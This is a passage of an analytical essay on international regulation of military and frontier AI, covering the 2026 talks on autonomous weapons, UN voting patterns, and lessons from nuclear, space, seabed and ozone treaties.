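China's position is ambiguous. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover only machines that nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up little. Neither Løvold nor Stanciuc names China among the states that held out in November, and it had no need to hold out because Russia and the United States were objecting. India has long called a binding treaty premature. Israel, like Russia, has argued that existing law is enough.

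Two days before the conference ended, Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen, by Bessent's account, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The United States was thus willing to accept the principle bilaterally while resisting a treaty in Geneva. A treaty would have given other states a say in what the principle meant and grounds to complain about breaches.

### Votes in New York and the military AI summits

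No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so its votes give a fuller picture of support. The Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia, Belarus, India and Mali voted against, while China and Israel abstained. The vote a year later was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. Most recently, on 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in favour, according to Løvold.

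Voting for these resolutions does not commit a state to a ban. The first mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, which even an opponent of a treaty could support. At least 65 of the 163 countries that voted in favour in October were not among the 98 that the campaign counted in November, though some of them do not belong to the CCW.

The United States voted for the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons and against the one in 2025. The main change between the two votes was a new administration with a much lower opinion of international rules. The country was already a leading military power in 2023, and it knew no less about autonomous weapons in 2025.

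A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has produced only soft law. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul the following year, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action". At the third, in A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, Reuters counted only 35 endorsers among the 85 countries attending, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The endorsers included Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

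South Korea and the United Kingdom accept principles on military AI while resisting a treaty, as one would expect of governments that understand the risks but want to preserve their military freedom. The American refusal to accept the principles is harder to explain this way, because they would not have been binding.

### Does capability predict opposition?

Ondřej Rosendorf's *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots* (2021) treats preventive arms control as a response to an expected military innovation. A state that expects a new weapon can try to acquire it or press for a ban before its rivals benefit. On this reasoning, states that cannot keep up should support a ban most strongly. Humanitarian commitment is the obvious alternative explanation, but the two are hard to separate because a small state with no arms industry gives up little by holding strong principles about weapons.

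States' early positions fit the idea fairly well. By 2020, Human Rights Watch had found that 97 countries had stated a view on autonomous weapons, and that 30 of them had called for a ban. Those 30 included Uganda, Bolivia and Djibouti, but not the United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea or the United Kingdom. China was among the 30 only because it defined autonomous weapons narrowly.

The states reported to have resisted binding rules in 2026 were generally larger military spenders than those that proposed treaty negotiations. Six of the seven resisting states were among the world's twelve largest military spenders in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and the seventh, Turkey, was not far behind. None of the seven proposing states was in the top fifteen. The comparison covers only fourteen states, all chosen because they took a prominent position,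 so it is weak evidence about the other parties.

Capability in frontier AI predicts a state's position on a treaty less well. Russia did more than any other state to stop negotiations, yet it is far behind the United States and China in general-purpose models. It has a large army that uses drones every day. A drone that recognises a tank needs far less computing power than a frontier model, so many more states can build autonomous weapons than can build frontier AI. A state's position seems to depend on whether its government expects to use such weapons, which fits Watts's view that states seldom give up effective ones.

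Several states do not fit a simple division between those with the technology and those without it.

| State | Military position | Stance on rules | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Has a substantial arms industry | Proposed treaty negotiations | Few wars in which it would need the weapons |
| Pakistan | Has nuclear weapons and armed drones | Called for a ban as early as 2013 | India has a larger technology industry |
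| France | Has nuclear weapons and a large arms industry | Wanted a text with binding and non-binding parts | Wants some rules without losing military options |
| Germany | Is a major arms exporter | Backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol | Similar to France |
| Turkey | Exports armed drones | Resisted binding rules | Protects an export industry |
| Belarus and Mali | Have little advanced technology | Voted against the 2023 resolution | Depend on Russian military support |

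The reasons in the last column are inferences, and some may be wrong. But a government could understand the technology and still hold any of these positions. Turkey's delegate in the expert group, for example, was well enough prepared to attach a specific understanding to Turkey's acceptance of the September report, according to another United Nations transcript.

Ukraine is perhaps in the most difficult position. Russian jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukraine benefits from software that guides the drone through the last part of its flight. Campaigners say that armies have already tested or used autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Ukrainians are also likely to be the victims of Russian autonomous weapons. A treaty that bound both countries might protect them, but one that Russia refused to join would restrict only Ukraine. The principles Ukraine endorsed in A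 Coruña do not carry that risk.

### States that asked for rules without having the weapons

Caribbean states called for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons in 2023, and West African states did so in Freetown in 2024. Most of these governments could not build an advanced autonomous weapon. Their demands count heavily against the strong form of the epistemic argument, which holds that states without know-how do not see the need for rules.

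They had help, however, from campaigners and the ICRC. Stop Killer Robots sent states a briefing in August 2026 that set out the timetable and procedures for the rest of the year, which is useful to a mission with three diplomats. In 2021, the ICRC had recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, as well as those that target people, and limiting the targets, duration and location of use for all others. A foreign ministry could adopt this position without hiring an engineer. This suggests that outsiders can supply missing expertise quite cheaply, not that states never needed it.

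The seven states behind the November proposal also fit a weaker version of the epistemic argument. Four of them, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand, are rich countries with well-staffed ministries. The other three are in Latin America, and none of the seven is in Africa or Asia. Many governments were willing to support a treaty, but fewer seem to have had the staff to lead the effort.

At least thirty CCW parties are also missing from the campaign's count of 98 supporters. Reports describe the positions of perhaps ten of them. Some of the other twenty or so may have been following an ally, and others may have had no view. If ignorance kept any states silent, they are probably among these twenty, but this group did not stop the negotiations.

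Autonomous weapons are also easier to judge than most uses of AI. A diplomat can picture a drone that hunts people, and doesn't need to know how its software works to decide whether a machine should be allowed to choose whom to kill. Judging a threshold for training compute takes more technical knowledge. No body working on general-purpose AI has the standing of the ICRC, which rests on more than a century of work on the laws of war. Governments that managed to form a view on autonomous weapons may therefore still struggle to form one on a draft treaty on frontier models.

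As the draft changed, the states that opposed a treaty replaced a duty to negotiate with weaker wording, and a protocol with an instrument of uncertain status. The precision of these changes suggests that the barrier was political. At least in this case, states' interests were the larger obstacle, since states with little capability had already asked for rules and well-informed states refused them.

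### A treaty without the major military powers

Løvold concludes that states serious about regulating these weapons will have to do it outside the CCW. The landmine ban is a precedent. A CCW conference tightened the rules on mines in 1996 without banning them, and Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban elsewhere. They finished in less than a year, at a conference in Oslo that could decide by vote, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India did not sign.

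Members of the mine ban treaty have still destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and most countries that once made mines have stopped. The United States rarely used mines for decades, but it had suspended exports before the treaty existed, so the treaty was not the only reason for its restraint. The treaty's limits became clear when security worsened. In 2024 the United States supplied mines to Ukraine, a party to the treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear Russia, which never joined.

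A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would lack some of the mine ban's advantages. Most of its likely members have few such weapons to destroy, and compliance would be hard to inspect because it depends on software. Mines injure and kill people for years after a war, which helped campaigners show the harm they cause. But if an autonomous drone kills civilians, investigators may never establish whether a person chose the target.

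Such a treaty might have more effect on trade. Turkey has sold armed drones to more than thirty countries, many of which lack a large arms industry. If enough customers promised not to buy drones that select human targets, manufacturers would have reason to build in human approval, and might find it cheaper to sell one version to everyone. The treaty could also affect alliances, since a Belgian officer in a joint headquarters would have to ask how an American weapon chose its targets before helping to use it.

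A treaty's effect on customary law is less certain. A widely supported treaty could help show what states believe the law requires, but Russia and the United States have objected early and repeatedly, and could argue that any resulting customary rule does not bind them. States would also disagree again over whose practice counts most, since those with the weapons would mostly be outside the treaty.

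Supporters could instead ask the General Assembly to start negotiations. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 by 154 votes to 3, a few days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it at a UN conference. But the United States voted for that treaty, whereas on autonomous weapons a majority could outvote the United States and Russia without changing what either country's military does.

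The effect of a treaty therefore depends largely on the countries between the two camps. France and Germany did not reject an international text, and the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea have well-equipped armies and close ties to states that want a treaty. If several of these five joined, the treaty would restrict armies that could use autonomous weapons in large numbers. These countries would probably ask for exceptions for missile defence and a looser test of human control, and the original supporters would have to decide how much of the ban to give up to get them to sign.

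## What became of earlier technologies that few states held

When governments began to negotiate over nuclear weapons, outer space, the deep seabed and ozone-depleting chemicals, a few states held most of the technology in each case. These cases have a longer record than the talks on autonomous weapons, which have produced no treaty so far and therefore provide no evidence of how well unequal states keep their bargains.

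### Nuclear weapons

Governments first tried to control nuclear weapons when only the United States had them. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that an international organisation should control everything from uranium to power stations, but the Soviet Union distrusted the plan and rejected it. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed instead that states share nuclear materials and expertise widely, in return for a promise from recipients not to build bombs. As Chesterman recounts in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), this bargain became the basis of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which states created in 1957.

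Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, started the push for a treaty to stop their spread. It proposed its first resolution at the UN in 1959, and by 1961 it was asking for a pact between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. According to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, the Irish regarded American support as indispensable and got it only after Kennedy became president. The United States and the Soviet Union had their own reasons to agree, since both worried about a nuclear-armed West Germany. Kennedy also warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

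The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in August 1967. The drafts had no article on disarmament and no agreed text on inspections, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). Mexico and other states outside the two blocs pressed for changes, and the final treaty of 1968 covers both subjects. The Acronym Institute nevertheless describes the text as largely the product of talks between the two governments. Other states were able to add promises to the treaty without removing its division between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states.

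The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA inspect their nuclear materials, which the five do not have to do. In return, members have a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. Each of the five can also veto any amendment.

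States without nuclear weapons have refrained from building them more consistently than states with them have disarmed. American intelligence agencies warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build nuclear weapons. Only five more have done so (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea), and South Africa later gave them up. Scholars disagree about how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contributed to this. Etel Solingen, whom the National Security Archive cites, thinks that leaders' need to stay in power at home may have mattered more.

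Nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026, and all nine had strengthened their arsenals during the previous year, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026). The total had fallen from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s, mostly through cuts by Washington and Moscow as the Cold War ended. Ford, who until shortly before had been the most senior American official for arms control, points out in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* (2021) that the NPT itself left the existing arsenals alone.

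States without nuclear weapons had one good chance to demand more in 1995, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's first 25 years ended and a majority of members could extend it for a limited time or indefinitely. They extended it indefinitely, and so lost the option of making each renewal depend on progress towards disarmament. Members still review the treaty about every five years, but its duties continue even if they cannot agree on a final document. In May 2026 they failed to agree on one for the third conference in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The main dispute was over a sentence about Iran.

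### Outer space and the Moon

In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union, the only states that had sent people into space, both joined the Outer Space Treaty. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit, lets every state explore space freely and forbids any state to claim the Moon as its territory. Each of the two gave up things it had little immediate use for, in return for its rival doing the same. The other states lost nothing and gained an assurance that nobody would own the Moon before they could get there.

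Most of the Outer Space Treaty's rules already existed as soft law. Negotiators based the treaty largely on a 1963 UN declaration, according to Spacehubs Africa's *International Collaboration*. The treaty has lasted almost sixty years and still attracts members. Malaysia ratified it in October 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*.

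The 1979 Moon Agreement placed greater demands on the leading states. It calls the Moon and its natural resources the "common heritage of mankind", and its members commit to setting up an international regime for mining once mining becomes feasible. The Soviet Union had proposed an agreement on the Moon, but much of the support for this one came from developing countries. Fukushima (2026) finds that the growing number of newly independent states on the UN's space committee helped make adoption possible, while technologically advanced states resisted the detailed rules on resources. The General Assembly adopted the text without a vote.

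Neither of the two leading space powers joined the Moon Agreement. American space enthusiasts campaigned against it, and an officer of the National Space Society later boasted that they had "worked successfully to block" it. NTI's *Moon Agreement* lists 18 ratifications, but Saudi Arabia has since withdrawn. Mayer noted in *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later* (2022) that no member launched its own astronauts or planned to. The agreement therefore binds mostly states that could not mine the Moon.

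The United States has since developed rules it prefers. In 2015, Congress gave Americans the right to own resources they extract in space, and a 2020 White House order declared that the country does not view space as a "global commons". NASA launched the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that accept mining, the same year. Oman became the 61st country to sign them in January 2026, according to the National Space Facilities Control and Test Center's *Oman signed the Artemis Accords* (2026). More than three times as many states have signed the Accords as ever ratified the Moon Agreement.

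The distribution of space technology changed little between 1967 and 1979, so inequality alone cannot explain why the leading states accepted the Outer Space Treaty but refused the Moon Agreement. They probably did so because the first treaty required them to give up little, whereas the second would have made them share profits they might one day earn.

### The deep seabed

Governments were also arguing about the phrase "common heritage" in negotiations on the law of the sea. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, had called in 1967 for the seabed beyond national waters to become the common heritage of mankind. Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt and copper. Only companies from a few industrial countries had the equipment to try to collect them, and developing countries feared these companies would take the best sites. Countries that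 mined the same metals on land also feared that prices would fall.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, gave developing countries much of what they wanted. It set up an International Seabed Authority to license mining and limit production, and gave the Authority its own mining company, the Enterprise. A company that wanted a licence had to propose two sites of similar value, so that the Authority could reserve one for the Enterprise or a developing country. The company also had to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy something equivalent on the open market.

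Governments adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and President Reagan named the forced sale of technology among his objections. The United States treated most of the convention's other rules, which cover fishing and navigation, as customary law. It could therefore claim the navigation rights without joining, and so had less reason to accept the mining rules as part of a wider bargain.

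By late 1993 sixty states had ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, enough for it to enter into force a year later. Almost all were developing countries, and they faced paying for the International Seabed Authority without the states that had the money and the mining technology. So in 1994 governments adopted a second agreement that removed the duty to transfer mining technology and the limits on production. It also gave industrial states more power to block the Authority's decisions. Germany joined the convention that year, and Japan, France, the United Kingdom and Russia followed by 1997. The United States signed the new agreement, but the Senate has not approved it.

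Developing countries kept their access to the reserved sites. Nauru and Tonga, neither of which could build a mining ship, have sponsored exploration there by subsidiaries of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. But even this weaker bargain depends on American restraint. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters, and The Metals Company applied for one within days, bypassing the Authority.

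### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on CFCs is the most successful of these bargains. A few chemical companies, mostly in the United States, Western Europe and Japan, made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. China and India used few CFCs, but both expected to need many more refrigerators. If they had built their own CFC factories, they could have undone the cuts made elsewhere. This gave them bargaining power that states without rockets or mining ships had lacked.

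The United States, a leading producer of CFCs, also wanted limits on them. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), a comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports a government estimate that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits worth more than a hundred times its costs, largely by preventing skin cancers. Cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile for the country even if no others had joined it. This put it close to Olson's case of a member that gains enough to pay for everything itself. DuPont had opposed controls for years but began to support them in 1986, when it was well placed to sell substitutes.

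The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and gave developing countries an extra ten years. Its members also had to stop trading in CFCs with states outside it, and later to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. When few countries had joined, one that stayed out could still trade with most of the world, but once nearly all had joined, it would have had almost no foreign customers for refrigerators that contained CFCs.

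The ozone fund that persuaded China and India to join the Montreal Protocol began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if both joined. It paid the extra cost of converting factories to substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. The seabed convention had tried to make companies hand over technology, but the ozone fund paid for it, so the technology's suppliers had less reason to resist.

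Every UN member had ratified the protocol by 2009. It also became much stricter. In 1990 members replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and two years later they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996. Members can tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the industrial members, and the decision binds even those who voted against it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising unexpectedly, and air measurements pointed to eastern China as a major source. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

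### Early rules, late rules and lock-in

Rabitz argues that the timing of a rule also affects what it can achieve. When a technology is new, governments know little about its effects, and a few states hold most of it. Both obstacles shrink as the technology spreads through trade, imitation and general economic development, so states find it easier to agree on binding rules. But lock-in also makes it harder to change direction, as companies build factories, engineers learn one way of working, and public agencies form around the technology.

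International rules therefore tend to start out shallow, as declarations and guidelines. Later rules are binding but mostly codify what states and companies already do. Rabitz adds that the early guidelines also contribute to lock-in, because negotiators build on existing texts.

A simple example shows how much this could weaken a rule. Suppose that after *t* years states can agree on *t*/20 of the rule they would ideally want, while lock-in leaves 1 − *t*/20 of the technology open to change. The rule's effect is the product of the two. It is 9% of the ideal after two years, because states agree on so little, and 9% again after eighteen years, because so little can still change. The effect is greatest after ten years, when it reaches 25%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Rabitz expects technology rules to disappoint however well governments time them.

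Rabitz's argument extends one from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge observed that people can easily control a technology while it is new, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Accurate forecasts of the harms would largely remove this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, but not Rabitz's version of it, because well-informed states could still want different rules while only a few of them held the technology.

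Synthetic biology is Rabitz's example of the early stage. Besides the limited responses on mosquitoes and biological weapons, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity have adopted non-binding decisions that mostly repeat existing duties. No single industry has formed around the whole field, so Rabitz sees no lock-in yet. He expects the weak texts to become more binding over time, with little change in content.

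Nuclear power is his example of the late stage. In 2024, about seventy years after the first reactors started running, 32 countries had them, although half of the reactors were in China, France and the United States. The rules on nuclear safety hardened in steps.

| Period | Main international rules |
|---|---|
| Before the Chernobyl accident of 1986 | Binding conventions on liability for accidents (1960 and 1963) and on protecting nuclear material from theft (1980); non-binding IAEA safety standards (1978) |
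| Within a year of Chernobyl | Binding conventions on notifying other states of an accident and on helping them respond |
| 1988 to 1997 | A protocol linking the two liability systems; binding conventions on reactor safety (1994), and on waste and extra compensation (1997) |

Within a year of Chernobyl spreading radioactive fallout across Europe, states adopted conventions that dealt with the aftermath of accidents, not their prevention, and mostly made existing guidelines binding. The 1994 convention did the same for technical safety standards. Its provision on shutting down unsafe reactors is vague, and its system for checking compliance is weak. Menno Kamminga, a lawyer whom Rabitz cites, attributes such gaps to rules that followed the nuclear industry's preferences.

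### Where the timing argument falls short

Rabitz chose his two cases to illustrate a theory, so they cannot establish a general law, and he does not claim that they do. He also has to compare the actual nuclear rules with the better ones that states would supposedly have adopted without lock-in, and nobody can observe what states would have adopted. Governments might have refused to give international inspectors power over their reactors just as firmly in 1955 as they did in 1994.

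The early nuclear liability conventions also fit the theory poorly, since they were binding when few countries had reactors. They made operators liable for accidents but let governments cap the amounts, which helped a young industry find investors and insurance. States can apparently agree on binding rules early if those that hold the technology want them. The Outer Space Treaty also fits this explanation, although it supports Rabitz in one respect, since it turned a four-year-old declaration into law.

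The ozone treaty seems to contradict the idea that lock-in limits governments to writing down existing practice. By 1987, CFCs had been in use for more than half a century, and refrigerators, air conditioners and factories depended on them. Governments still agreed to halve the use of this profitable product and then to abolish it. Production was still concentrated in a few countries, and scientists were still arguing about the Antarctic ozone hole.

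Rabitz allows for exceptions depending on the type of good and the design of the institution. This is reasonable but makes the theory harder to test. The ozone case shows that lock-in depends partly on how much it costs to switch. Once companies had substitutes and a deadline, they replaced equipment that had seemed indispensable. Members could also start with a moderate rule and tighten it by vote, so they could act early and adjust as they learned more.

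### Whether the gap in AI capability will close

If AI follows the pattern Rabitz describes, uncertainty and inequality should both decline, and agreement should become easier.

Existing AI capabilities are spreading. Open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, and reaching a given level of capability takes less computing power every year. A state that could not have run a leading model in 2025 can probably run an equally capable one now. Nuclear power, by comparison, took decades to reach 32 countries.

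Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, costs rise almost fourteenfold in three years, and few governments could afford to keep producing frontier models for long. The five largest American owners of AI compute have also been increasing their share of the world's total.

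The use of AI in AI research could widen the lead. Suppose a follower is six months behind. If the leader's unreleased models make its research 50% faster, and the follower's older models make its research 30% faster, the follower falls another 0.2 months behind every month. After a year it would be 8.4 months behind, measured at today's pace. If open-weight models helped the follower as much as the leader's models helped the leader, the gap would stay at six months. Nobody outside the leading companies can measure the difference between the two speedups well.

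Most likely, any particular capability will reach most countries within a year or so, while the frontier will stay in the United States and China for at least the next few years. That would be worse than the pattern Rabitz describes. Inequality would fade for last year's models but not for the newest ones, and each generation would bring new uncertainty about what it could do. Lock-in would keep growing as hospitals, banks and armies built their systems around AI. Governments that waited for the easier negotiations Rabitz expects might never get them.

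If early texts shape later law, it matters much who writes today's soft law on AI. States absent from the Paris Call, or from the talks on what counts as a dangerous model, might find the resulting definitions in a binding treaty ten years later. Setting precise limits early also carries risks. Ford describes how League of Nations delegates in the 1920s tried to limit air forces but could not agree whether to count engine horsepower, payload or personnel. Each measure had supporters whose own air forces would benefit from it, and governments could convert civilian aircraft for war. A treaty that set a limit based on the number of operations used to train a model might lead to similar disputes.

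### How AI differs from the older technologies

Each of the older bargains relied on conditions that AI lacks, at least in part.

| Technology | What helped the rule | How AI differs |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Bombs need scarce materials that inspectors can weigh and count | Anyone can copy a trained model, although large training runs still need many chips |
| Outer space | Launches are visible, and the states gave up little of immediate value in 1967 | Companies train and use models out of sight, and already earn large revenues from them |
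| Deep seabed | Mining had not begun, so states could revise the rules before anyone depended on them | Industries and armies already depend on AI |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Substitutes kept the benefits, and scientists could detect cheating in the air | No substitute offers the same capability without the same risks, and no instrument detects a secret training run from afar |

The nuclear bargain has attracted the most interest as a model for AI. Chesterman (2021) proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would help states share the benefits of AI while enforcing a few prohibitions, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. The offer of technology should appeal to many governments, since people in developing countries often worry less about misuse of AI than about "missed uses", as Chesterman notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025). But uranium in a power station needs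 further enrichment or reprocessing before it can be used in a bomb, and inspectors can watch for that, whereas a capable open-weight model supplied to a hospital could immediately help with a cyberattack.

Another difference is that private companies own most frontier AI. The five nuclear-weapon states owned their bombs, and the two space powers ran their own programmes, so a government that signed a treaty was mostly promising to restrain itself. AI is closer in this respect to seabed mining and CFCs, where governments also had to regulate firms with money at stake. American mining interests helped keep the United States out of the law of the sea convention. DuPont eventually supported the ozone treaty, but it had another product to sell.
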